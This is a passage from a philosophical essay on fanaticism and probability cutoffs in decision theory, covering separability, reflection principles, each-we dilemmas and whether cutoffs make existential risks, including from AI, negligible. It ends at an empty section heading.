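If the past is worth 0 or 500, the 300 lives are a step upwards with a probability of 1%, so they don't count under the rule. If it is worth −500, every possible total is below zero, and the steps run downwards from zero. The long shot is certain to leave the total at −200 or lower and has a 99% chance of leaving it another 300 lower. Neither step is improbable enough to drop, so the score is −200 − 0.99 × 300 = −497. Someone who follows this rule should save the one life if ancient history was happy and take the long shot if it was miserable enough.

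Other cutoff rules pass this test. Under naive discounting and tail discounting, adding 500 to every outcome raises both scores by 500. Rules that count changes from a baseline leave out the past.

### A past of unknown value

Nobody knows how much happiness and suffering the past contained, so what we add to each option is a prospect. Under separability for risky prospects, adding the same prospect to both options never changes their ranking. This condition is stronger than background independence, and combining it with stochastic dominance leads to fanaticism.

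Kosonen, following Russell, proves this with a distant planet that nobody can affect. In a simplified version, the choice is between saving one life for sure and taking a 40% chance of saving three, and the planet's population depends on the same random event as the gamble.

| Probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life for sure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 |
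| One life plus the planet | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gamble plus the planet | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If we include the planet, saving one life gives a 40% chance of a total of one, a 30% chance of two, and a 30% chance of three. The gamble gives a 30% chance of one, a 30% chance of two, and a 40% chance of three, so it is better by stochastic dominance. By separability, it must also be better without the planet.

The same method works for any probability. For a one-in-a-trillion chance, the planet would be empty if the gamble succeeded and otherwise equally likely to have any population from one to a trillion. If success would save a trillion and one lives, the gamble plus the planet's population dominates saving one life for sure plus that population. Separability then implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving slightly more than a trillion people is better than saving one person for sure.

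A defender of cutoffs could object that the planet is contrived, since it is empty exactly when the gamble pays off. Wilkinson's version avoids this by making the remote value independent of the gamble. Let the safe option add *v* for sure and the long shot add *V* with probability ε, and let *B* be the unknown value of the past. The safe option lifts the total to some level *u* if *B* alone would have fallen short by no more than *v*. The long shot does so if it succeeds and *B* would have fallen short by no more than *V*. The long shot is therefore at least as likely to reach *u* if

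ε × P(*B* falls short of *u* by at most *V*) ≥ P(*B* falls short of *u* by at most *v*).

When this holds at every level, and strictly at some, the long shot dominates. This can happen if *B* follows a Laplace or Cauchy distribution, both of which give extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. The distribution's scale must be at least *v*/ε, and the prize must be large enough. For a one-in-a-trillion chance to be better than saving one life for certain, the scale must be at least a trillion lives.

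That is more people than have ever lived, so uncertainty about ancient Egypt could hardly be enough. Wilkinson grants that someone may know too much about Egypt for the problem to arise there. But Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) suggests that people often are, or should be, uncertain enough about the rest of the universe that stochastic dominance alone requires them to rank options roughly by expected value. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney bases this on how little we know about the number of inhabited planets, and thinks it applies to many gambles with probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably much lower. Kosonen adds that uncertainty about remote facts produces dominance less readily when the probabilities are tiny and the prizes huge, so Tarsney thinks it is often permissible to turn down Pascal's mugger.

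The same reasoning applies to losses. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10²⁰ lives, and the official's health programme, the only source of risk, has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of causing one. If the official knew the value of the distant galaxies, tail discounting with a cutoff of 10⁻¹² would ignore the risk and the programme would go ahead. But if the official's beliefs about that value follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2 × 10¹⁸ lives, refusing the programme stochastically dominates accepting it. Tail discounting of totals respects dominance, so the official must now refuse, even though the programme and its risk are unchanged.

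### The Indology objection

Wilkinson's next objection involves the Indus Valley civilisation, which flourished from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and is less well understood than ancient Egypt. Suppose that all our uncertainty about the past concerns the Indus Valley, and that enough years of digging would reveal exactly how much value it contained.

1. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then for some sure good *v* and some probability ε, the long shot is no better than the safe option, however large the prize.
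2. By background independence, this remains true if we add any particular past to both options. Whatever the archaeologists find, the long shot will be no better than the safe option.
3. By stochastic dominance, if the uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough and the prize is large enough, the long shot is better before the dig.
4. Negative reflection is the principle that if one option would not be better than another given any possible answer to a question, it isn't better before we have the answer. By steps 2 and 4, the long shot isn't better before the dig.

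Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so anyone who accepts all three principles must drop the supposition in step 1 and accept fanaticism.

A tail discounter can avoid this only by rejecting negative reflection, since tail discounting satisfies the other two principles. They then rank the long shot above the safe option today, knowing they would withdraw this judgement whatever the dig turned up. Similarly, the official must refuse the health programme while astronomers are still surveying the galaxies, but will approve it once the survey is complete, whatever the survey finds. Wilkinson asks why anyone should wait for years of research when they already know what they will conclude from it, and thinks accepting fanaticism is much less absurd.

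Discounters who count only changes from a baseline would approve the programme both before and after the survey. They can do so because they violate stochastic dominance in step 3. Choosing a cutoff rule therefore partly means choosing which of the three principles to give up.

### Fanatics have the problem too

Fanatics can't fully keep either separability or reflection. If they could, these arguments would be very strong. In 2009 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a result about unbounded value, which Zachary Goodsell applied to population ethics in 2021. Russell used the result to show that stochastic dominance and full separability are inconsistent if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

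The simplest proof uses two tickets for the same coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the holder of the heads ticket plays a St. Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives; otherwise the ticket creates none. The tails ticket works the same way for tails. The tickets give the same chances of the same prizes, so by stochastic dominance they are equally good.

Now suppose the population of a distant galaxy equals the payout of the heads ticket, however the coin and the game turn out. Separability implies that the two tickets are still equally good when we add the galaxy to both. But the totals are as follows.

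| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket plus the galaxy | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Tails ticket plus the galaxy | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

With the heads ticket, the outcome includes either both the holder's prize and the galaxy's population or neither. With the tails ticket, it includes exactly one of them however the coin lands, so the total is always half of what the heads ticket gives when it wins. The tails ticket is better by stochastic dominance, so separability is false.

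The proof assumes only that the number of lives has no upper limit and that every life counts. It doesn't assume fanaticism or a cutoff, so people who maximise expected value and think value is unbounded must also let a distant galaxy affect their choices. Russell concludes that our intuitions about separability, however strong, can't be trusted. Beckstead and Thomas had suggested that modest violations of separability might be acceptable and that only dramatic ones are a problem for opponents of fanaticism. Russell isn't sure what that distinction amounts to. One difference is that the fanatic's violation needs a game with infinitely many possible prizes, while the planet with a trillion possible populations is enough to make a discounter violate separability.

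That suggests limiting separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. The limited principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, and the argument from the distant planet still works with it. But Russell can't see what would justify it without also justifying the full principle. If remote events are irrelevant because no option affects them, they are irrelevant however many ways they might have gone. Wilkinson rejects the limited principle for similar reasons in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. The limited principle would allow today's decisions to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St. Petersburg game. It also wouldn't apply to a past whose value might be any number between 0 and 1,000, since there are infinitely many such numbers.

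### What happens to reflection

Negative reflection causes even more trouble for the Indology argument. Kosonen sets out two results based on Wilkinson's and Russell's work. Stochastic dominance, negative reflection and background independence together imply fanaticism, but stochastic dominance and negative reflection alone imply that fanaticism is false.

The proof of the negative result compares two St. Petersburg games played with different coins. The sweetened game always creates one extra happy life, so it is better than the ordinary one by stochastic dominance. But if the prizes grow fast enough, a fanatic prefers an unplayed game to any finite prize, as Beckstead and Thomas showed. Whatever the sweetened game's result, the fanatic would therefore prefer the unplayed ordinary game, and negative reflection implies that the sweetened game isn't better before either is played. So a fanatic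 must reject either stochastic dominance or negative reflection.

The Indology argument relies on both of them, so its premises can't all be true. Wilkinson accused opponents of fanaticism of making judgements they know they would withdraw if they learned more, but fanatics who respect dominance do the same with the sweetened game.

Negative reflection also has a problem that doesn't involve large numbers. Russell imagines someone who can't rank a wilderness hike against a one-person show, even if one of them comes with a free sticker. This person compares two plans that depend on a coin toss. The first gives the hike with a sticker on heads and the show on tails, while the second gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first plan is better by stochastic dominance, because it offers the same chances of a hike and a show, plus a possible sticker. But it isn't better given heads,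 because the hike with a sticker is no better than the show, and it isn't better given tails, because the show is no better than the hike. People who think some goods are incomparable in this way therefore have a reason to reject negative reflection, whatever they think of fanaticism.

Russell still finds much to recommend reflection principles, because it seems that someone who can wait for more information before choosing should do at least as well as someone who chooses now. Discounters also violate these principles in much simpler cases than fanatics do. In the earlier example of a bad gamble that takes place only if an unlikely event happens, a discounter preferred the mixture with a 1% risk of losing a million dollars, even though it was worse if the event happened and equally good if it didn't. That conflict needs only two possible answers, while the sweetened game needs infinitely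 many.

This matters because Russell also has an argument for fanaticism that uses only a finite principle, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options are equally good given that some event doesn't happen, their overall ranking must match their ranking given that it does. Together with background independence and some weaker assumptions, the principle implies fanaticism about gains or about losses.

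Russell illustrates why with a theory on which *n* happy lives have a utility of −2⁻ⁿ and people maximise expected utility. Each extra life adds half as much as the one before, and the total can never rise above zero, so there is no fanaticism about gains. Adding a fixed number of lives to every outcome multiplies every expected utility by the same positive factor, so the theory also satisfies background independence. But if we extend the formula to lives of suffering by counting them as negative values of *n*, the disutility doubles with each one. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 40 such lives then has an expected utility of about −2.1, which is worse than the −2 of one such life for sure. The theory is therefore fanatical about losses, so it would be a poor way for someone mainly worried about catastrophe to escape fanaticism.

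Discounters can avoid Russell's conclusion because their rules already violate the sure-thing principle. Russell finds neither side's arguments decisive and doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, but concludes that every consistent view is very strange.

### Wilkinson's repair

*Egyptology and Fanaticism* accepts that the inconsistency results rule out full separability and proposes a weaker version. Wilkinson would apply separability only when the remote prospect is probabilistically independent of the options, so that learning how the options turn out would reveal nothing about remote events. Most decisions meet this condition. For example, a health programme's success isn't evidence about what happened in the Indus Valley.

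The weaker principle no longer supports the argument from the distant planet, because the planet's population depends on the gamble. But it supports the argument that uses a Laplace or Cauchy distribution, in which the past is independent of both options. The long shot is better by stochastic dominance when the past is included. By the weaker principle, it is also better without the past, so fanaticism follows without negative reflection. The two tickets no longer produce a contradiction, because the galaxy's population depends on the same coin as the tickets. As far as Wilkinson can tell, the weaker principle, stochastic dominance and fanaticism are compatible.

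The restriction looks ad hoc unless there is a reason for it that doesn't also support full separability. Wilkinson considers four.

The simplest reply is that stochastic dominance and transitivity are more certain than separability, so we should keep only as much separability as those two principles allow. Wilkinson thinks this may be enough, but it is unlikely to persuade a discounter, who could equally say that we should keep only as much separability as the rejection of fanaticism allows.

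It might also seem natural for the ranking to change because correlations affect risk. Adding the galaxy to a heads ticket doubles the bet on heads, while adding it to a tails ticket hedges the bet. Wilkinson rejects this defence because the weaker principle and stochastic dominance together imply nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory, under which hedging makes no difference.

A third defence derives the weaker principle from a version of the sure-thing principle that covers infinitely many possibilities. Wilkinson rejects this too, because that version conflicts with fanaticism much as negative reflection does. It implies that one of two independent St. Petersburg games is better than the other, though both offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

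Wilkinson's favoured defence uses what he calls the Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle. It covers cases where each possible answer to some question would leave us with the same two options, except that every outcome of both is raised or lowered by a fixed amount. In such cases, if one option is better given every answer, it is better overall. The principle applies to the dig in the Indus Valley, because learning the value of an independent past just adds the same number to every outcome of the long shot and the safe option. It doesn't apply to the sweetened game, because learning the result replaces a gamble with a known prize.

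| Principle | What Wilkinson's argument keeps |
|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | All of it |
| Background independence | All of it, because a fixed past is independent of every option |
| Separability | Only for remote prospects that are independent of the options |
| Reflection and sure-thing reasoning | Only where every answer leaves the same choice, shifted by a fixed amount |

This argument improves on the Indology argument. A tail discounter has to say that a comparison can favor one option for every possible value of the past but favor the other option overall, even though it is the same comparison each time. That is harder to defend than rejecting negative reflection in general.

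The argument has a gap, however, if some options are unranked. The shifted principle applies only if one option is at least as good as the other given each answer. If the safe option and the long shot are incomparable for every possible past, the principle allows the long shot to be better while the past is unknown. Tarsney's view in *Exceeding Expectations* leaves options unranked in this way. As Russell describes it, stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choices under risk, and without enough remote uncertainty a fanatical gamble is neither better nor worse than a safe option. On this view, remote facts can still affect the ranking, but only by ranking options that were previously unranked.

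The repaired argument also rules out more than most people will want. By Wilkinson's own account, it excludes nearly every form of caution about value, including a preference for saving one life for sure over a 40% chance of saving three. Anyone confident in that preference has a reason unrelated to tiny probabilities to doubt one of the premises.

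## Would a reasonable cutoff make existential risk negligible?

The official's 10⁻¹⁵ was an invented figure, like most of the probabilities in the arguments about fanaticism. People have at least tried to estimate the risks of existential catastrophe, and many of their estimates are far higher. Kosonen's thesis ends with a chapter on whether a cutoff would undermine longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions, the possible effects of our acts on the far future matter most. Someone with a cutoff could object that the risks of catastrophe are too small to count, that the future is too small once we ignore unlikely scenarios, or that one person's effect on the risks is too small. Kosonen rejects all three objections.

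### How high are the risks?

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 6. He considered artificial intelligence the largest single risk, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. His figure for asteroids and comets was 1 in 1,000,000.

Most newer estimates concern AI. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports medians for four versions of the question, three of 5% and one of 10%. Well-known individuals often give higher figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer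 of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 10% when 241 language models were given the survey question, but the models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

Forecasters who have predicted short-term events accurately are less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together these "superforecasters" and experts on the various risks. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

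Even a 1% risk is a hundred times Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. Some individual risks are much lower. The table compares them with Buffon's cutoff, Condorcet's (1 in 144,768), the official's (10⁻¹²) and Monton's (1 in 2 quadrillion).

| Risk | Estimate | Cutoffs that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, researchers' median (no time limit) | 1 in 20 | None |
| AI catastrophe within 100 years, Kosonen's deliberately low figure | 1 in 1,000 | None |
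| Extinction by pandemic within 100 years | 1 in 22,000 | Buffon's |
| Asteroid or comet catastrophe within 100 years (Ord) | 1 in 1,000,000 | Buffon's and Condorcet's |
| Extinction by asteroid within 100 years | 1 in 15 billion | Buffon's and Condorcet's |

The last figure combines a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres across will hit the Earth with a 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone. The pandemic figure is much less certain, since different methods give estimates from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50.

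The AI estimates are weakly supported too. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) responds to a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. She objects that such numbers have no data behind them and make a wild claim look scientific. Surveys don't remove the guesswork either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median dates for two similar-sounding automation milestones were more than 69 years apart, depending on the wording.

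But these reasons for distrusting the 5% figure don't show that the risk is close to zero, as it would have to be to fall below a cutoff. The researchers' median would have to be more than 500 times too high for the risk to fall below Buffon's cutoff. Someone who thinks the worried researchers are probably wrong, but gives them a 1% chance of being right that the risk is 5%, should still put the risk at 1 in 2,000 or more. To get below Buffon's cutoff, they would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the researchers are wrong, and to get below Monton's, they would have to be almost completely certain.

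A critic could still get any risk below a cutoff by dividing it up. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1.4 in a million per day, which is below Condorcet's cutoff. To get below a cutoff of 10⁻¹², the critic would have to divide the century into intervals shorter than a sixteenth of a second. This is the familiar problem for naive discounting of how finely to describe outcomes. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, Kosonen says that ignoring a high total risk on these grounds "would be mad". That seems right, so the first objection has little force against the total risk or the risk from AI. Its force against the risk from asteroids depends on whose cutoff we use.

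### Fates worse than extinction

Tail discounting avoids the problem of fine descriptions, and Kosonen argues that it would not exclude near-term extinction even if it were very unlikely. The rule removes only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, so extinction counts if the chance of an outcome at least as bad and the chance of an outcome at least as good are both above the cutoff.

Suppose that extinction has a probability of one in a million, the cutoff is 1 in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance of a future so full of suffering that it is worse than extinction. Trimming the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 in 10,000, removes only a hundredth of those terrible futures, so it doesn't reach extinction. Nearly all the other futures are better than extinction, so trimming from the top doesn't reach it either. Extinction therefore counts at practically full weight, and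 so does a donation that slightly lowers its probability.

Kosonen thinks both conditions hold in reality. The suffering of people and animals may already outweigh the good in the world and may continue to do so, while technology may also make the future far better than the present. These claims are plausible, but the treatment of extinction then depends, oddly, on whether anything could be worse. If the donor in this example became convinced that nothing could be, extinction would fall into the left tail and be ignored. A one-in-a-million chance of a permanent tyranny worse than every other possible future would also be ignored, even though such a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe worse than extinction.

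Kosonen grants that some readers will count this against tail discounting, because it fails to ignore the small probabilities that people wanted to ignore. These readers can instead apply tail discounting to the differences an act makes compared with doing nothing. The rule then ignores a donor's small chance of preventing extinction, however likely extinction is, because preventing it would be an extreme and improbable gain. This version treats the donor's effect on the risk as negligible, rather than the risk itself.

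### How many future lives does the case need?

Kosonen uses an example from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in which a donor, Shivani, has $10,000. Saving a life with insecticide-treated bed nets costs a little over $4,000, so she can save about 2.5 lives that way. Kosonen compares this with what the money would achieve in three kinds of work to prevent extinction.

For AI safety, Shivani assumes that $1 billion would remove 1% of a 1 in 1,000 risk. Her gift is 1/100,000 of that sum, so it lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. For pandemics, $250 billion would remove 1% of the 1 in 22,000 risk. For asteroids, $1.2 billion would find almost all the remaining large ones, which would lower the 1 in 15 billion risk by 5%. Dividing 2.5 lives by the gift's reduction in each risk gives the number of far-future lives at which the gift does as much good as bed nets.

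| Gift of $10,000 to | Cut in extinction risk | Future lives needed | Expected survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The last column assumes a constant population of 11 billion who each live for 80 years, and the figure for AI leaves out lives in the next century. It also leaves out settlements on other planets and digital minds, which tail discounting might ignore as unlikely best cases. Based on the record of natural extinction risks alone, humanity can expect at least 87,000 more years, enough for 12 trillion lives. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical hominin species does, there would be 140 trillion lives. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion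 years, and if humanity lasts that long, even asteroid detection would be justified.

An expected survival of 265 years requires an extinction risk of no more than 0.38% per year. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18% per year, so AI safety passes the test even if we treat his whole estimate as extinction risk and assume it never falls. The other two causes fail the test on the same assumptions. An expected survival of 900,000 years requires a total risk of about 1 in 9,000 per century, which is about 1,500 times lower than Ord's figure. High estimates of risk were the best answer to the first objection, but they strengthen the second by shortening the expected future.

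### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad has developed this tension into a general criticism of longtermist calculations. *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* then considers an action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries alone. The action raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v* ÷ *r*, since humanity can then expect 1 ÷ *r* centuries, including this one. The action is therefore worth

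*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

The level of risk cancels out, and even eliminating all risk for a century is worth only one century of human life. If we instead fix the absolute reduction, as in Shivani's case, its value is the reduction multiplied by *v* ÷ *r*, so a higher background risk makes it less valuable. Kosonen, who mentions this model in a footnote, puts the value of a century at about 14 billion lives. With a total risk of 20% per century, Shivani's gift to AI safety is worth about seven lives and her gift to pandemic prevention about 0.001 lives. With a total risk of 1%, the figures are about 140 lives and 0.03 lives.

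People who think existential risk is high can still place great value on reducing it if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries at the present level of value, but if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, it is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should devote a great deal to surviving. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass soon, because more powerful technologies will probably follow the new ones that make this century risky.

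Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the point to the pandemic research from which Kosonen took the $250 billion. That research used three methods, and the one with the lowest risk estimates gave a cost of $31 to $1,600 per extra year of life. When Thorstad includes a background risk of 20% and assumes that the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. By comparison, global health charities can provide a year of life for about $100.

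Thorstad also objects to assuming a large and constant population. Birth rates have fallen so far that some demographers expect a long population decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman. Kosonen needs about 25 billion lives for AI safety, and some of the projected births will come within the next century, before her far future begins, so even her strongest case narrowly fails on this projection. But that case used a 1 in 1,000 risk from AI. With the researchers' median of 5%, the gift would reduce the risk by 50 times as much and pass easily, provided that $1 billion still removes 1% of the risk, which is a guess.

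Space settlement could make all these numbers small by comparison. Kosonen thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither settlement nor digital minds will happen, since no known law of physics rules them out. Thorstad discusses an estimate that the solar system could hold 10²⁷ future lives. A 20% risk per century reduces this to 4 × 10¹⁹, still more than enough for all three gifts. Whether a cutoff makes the future too small therefore depends mostly on whether settlement is likely enough to exceed the cutoff. It surely exceeds Monton's, and to exceed Buffon's it would need a probability above 1 in 10,000, which also seems modest.

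Thorstad's criticism doesn't affect someone who gives avoiding catastrophe strict priority, because a lexical ranking doesn't depend on how many lives are at stake. But the criticism does weaken the usual reason for adopting such a priority, which is that humanity has an astronomically large future to lose.

### One donor's effect

In the interview, Kosonen calls the objection about individual effects the strongest of the three. Shivani can grant that the risk from AI is high and the future large, and still object that her own $10,000 will almost certainly change nothing. State discounting distinguishes the state in which AI causes a catastrophe whatever she does, the state in which it never does, and the state in which her gift makes the difference. If the last state is improbable enough, she ignores it and buys bed nets.

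| Gift of $10,000 to | Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Official, 10⁻¹² | Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 1 in 10 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | Counted |
| Pandemic prevention, 1 in 50 trillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counted |
| Asteroid detection, 1 in 33,000 trillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

The cutoff also determines who has a longtermist reason to act. If a gift's effect is proportional to its size, a gift to AI safety reaches Monton's cutoff at five cents, Condorcet's at about $690 million and Buffon's at $10 billion. Kosonen accepts that very rich donors, and perhaps people who work directly on these risks, may have a large enough effect even though Shivani doesn't. It would be strange if preventing extinction justified a billionaire's gift but not the same total from 100,000 smaller donors.

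Kosonen first replies that state discounting has its own problems. A catastrophe could happen in many ways, some slightly worse than others, so grouping states by the value of their outcomes would split the difference-making state into many states with small probabilities. Someone could then ignore a large chance of preventing catastrophe. Grouping states by whether a catastrophe occurs avoids this, but Kosonen considers it arbitrary. Her objection to this grouping is fair, though it won't persuade someone who only thinks that a 1 in 10 billion effect is too small to bother with. Her other reply addresses that view.

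### The asteroid that nobody stops

An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and using one has a small cost. With Buffon's cutoff, we could imagine 100,000 independent systems that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is

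1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100,000 ≈ 99.3%.

But each operator sees a chance below the cutoff, ignores it and saves the cost of firing. The asteroid hits.

Derek Parfit called such situations, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by the same standards, each-we dilemmas. Maximizing expected value doesn't lead to this result. If the other 99,999 systems are going to fire, one more still adds about one in three million to the chance of survival. With eight billion people alive, that saves some 2,700 lives in expectation.

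Kosonen says people with a cutoff can avoid the dilemma only by accepting what she calls collective difference-making, which means taking other people's choices into account and asking whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. They could do this by lowering the cutoff until no such dilemmas arise, or by treating everyone's choices as if one person faced them in sequence. The second option takes Monton's answer to repeated risks within one life and extends it to many people.

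Kosonen then argues that cutoffs give no reason to reject longtermism, whether or not collective difference-making is plausible. If it is, Shivani should count her gift, because she and the other donors together can reduce the risk by a non-negligible amount. If it isn't, cutoffs lead to each-we dilemmas and are themselves implausible.

The first half of this argument works only if the cutoff is low enough. On Kosonen's own figures, the full $1 billion for AI safety reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's cutoff but only a tenth of Buffon's. The $250 billion for pandemics reduces the risk by 1 in 2.2 million and the $1.2 billion for asteroids by 1 in 300 billion, so both reductions would fall below both cutoffs even if one person could spend all the money. More donors can't help much with asteroids, because the entire risk is only 1 in 15 billion. Kosonen accepts that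 there may be some risks we can't affect even together. If the risk from AI is the researchers' 5% rather than her 1 in 1,000, however, the $1 billion for AI safety reduces it by 1 in 2,000, which is above every cutoff in the table.

### Why should the group's chances matter to me?

The other half of Kosonen's argument assumes that a defender of cutoffs can't accept each-we dilemmas. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of the chapter, is willing to accept them. The commenter argues that a utilitarian compares the possible results of the options actually available. Shivani can choose where her $10,000 goes but doesn't control anyone else's money, so everyone giving isn't one of her options, and the probability of its effect shouldn't influence her.

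Kosonen mentions several theories that could give it influence. Some philosophers think groups have reasons to act, and that each member then has a reason to do their part. Julia Nefsky argues that a person can help bring about a result without making a difference to whether it happens, as when someone votes for a candidate who wins easily. But she has also suggested that she doesn't have in mind cases like the asteroid, where each person has a small independent chance of triggering the result. Rule consequentialists, who follow the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them, would presumably fire at the asteroid.

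Evidential decision theory can also make the group's chances relevant to my choice, without any appeal to duties of groups. Under this theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen, whether or not the act causes it. If the other operators think much as I do, my firing is evidence that they will fire too, and so that the asteroid will probably miss. But if I expect them to decide on quite different grounds, my decision is little evidence of what they will do, and I should go back to ignoring the chance.

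Anyone who accepts one of these theories must still say which people belong to the group. The dilemma can return between generations if the group contains only people now alive, and between planets if it contains only people on Earth. Kosonen imagines an asteroid approaching each of many inhabited planets, each with one defence system that is unlikely to work. If everyone fired, at least one planet would probably survive, but if nobody considered people on other planets, nobody would fire and no planet would survive. Widening the group to include those people makes Shivani's decision depend on what aliens are facing, which again violates separability. It may also leave her with no small probabilities that she can ignore.

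Someone applying the cutoff would need to know how many such choices other people face, which nobody knows. The cutoff can also make her estimate circular. If there is a tiny chance that countless other agents face choices like hers, she would estimate a small group by ignoring that chance and an enormous one by counting it, and either estimate would justify the decision that produced it.

### The small added risks return

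A donor who counts a small reduction in risk because many other people can make similar ones has no obvious reason not to judge small increases together as well, even if a cutoff would allow each one on its own. The official's health programme adds 10⁻¹⁵, and many other officials approve programmes. If each of the eight billion people alive did one thing a day that independently added 10⁻¹⁵ to the chance of catastrophe, the total would pass Condorcet's cutoff within a day and Buffon's within a fortnight.

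Once the combined risk from a group of programmes exceeds the cutoff, an official who gives strict priority to avoiding existential catastrophe must again refuse every helpful programme that adds to that risk. An official who maximises expected value can still approve programmes that save enough lives to make up for their share of it.

One way to count the gifts and still excuse the programmes is to group only people who share an endeavour, a restriction Kosonen considers. Donors to AI safety are trying to achieve something together, whereas nobody who approves a health programme is trying to bring about extinction. But this restriction excuses too much. Suppose 100,000 laboratories run unrelated experiments, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing a pathogen that kills everyone. They share no endeavour, so under Buffon's cutoff each may go ahead, although together they have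 a 99.3% chance of causing extinction. The numbers are the same as in the asteroid case, and it would be hard to explain why the operators had to consider one another but the laboratories didn't.

A better dividing line is whether the small chances are independent. Kosonen points out that if a googolplex of people all met Pascal's mugger, paying him together would hardly improve their odds, because either he has magic powers or he doesn't. They can therefore combine their chances and still ignore him. The same applies to added risks that all depend on one far-fetched hypothesis, since a billion acts can't make a catastrophe more likely than the hypothesis itself. If the official's 10⁻¹⁵ depends on such a hypothesis, it stays negligible however many programmes go ahead. But if each programme carries its own small chance of an accident, the risks add up, and an official who accepts Kosonen's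 remedy has to count them.

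## Can catastrophe keep its priority without a cutoff?

An official who must count every added risk of catastrophe, however small, can still start the health programme if catastrophe is exactly as likely with the programme as without it.

### Netting out unknown effects

Suppose the official thinks the programme will either raise the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁵ or lower it by the same amount. One of the people it saves might build a terrible weapon, or might invent the defence against one. If the two effects are equally likely, the expected change is zero and the programme goes ahead. But if the official is 51% confident that the programme raises the risk, the expected change is

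0.51 × 10⁻¹⁵ − 0.49 × 10⁻¹⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁷,

and the lexical ranking forbids it. At 49% the ranking requires it.

Real evidence seldom balances exactly. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* objects in a comment that putting existential risk first assumes we know how to reduce it. For the risk from AI, we could try to slow development, or we could continue in the hope of learning how to make AI systems safe before someone reckless builds a dangerous one. There are serious arguments for both, and they don't cancel out just because nobody knows how to weigh them against each other.

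The official could avoid settling on one probability and call an option safer only if it carries less risk under every credible model. When the models rank the options' risks differently, the official would choose the option that saves more lives. This rule can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. The added risks below are in units of 10⁻¹⁵.

| | Lives saved | Added risk, model 1 | Added risk, model 2 |
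|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Small programme | 1,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Large programme | 2,000 | 2 | 4 |

The two models differ on whether the small programme is riskier than refusing, so the official prefers the small programme. They also differ on which programme is riskier, so the official prefers the large one. But the large programme is riskier than refusing under both models, so the official prefers refusing to the large programme, and the preferences form a cycle. The official can avoid the cycle by leaving options unranked whenever the models differ on which is riskier, but then has no guidance in most of the cases where it was wanted.

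### A ceiling on value

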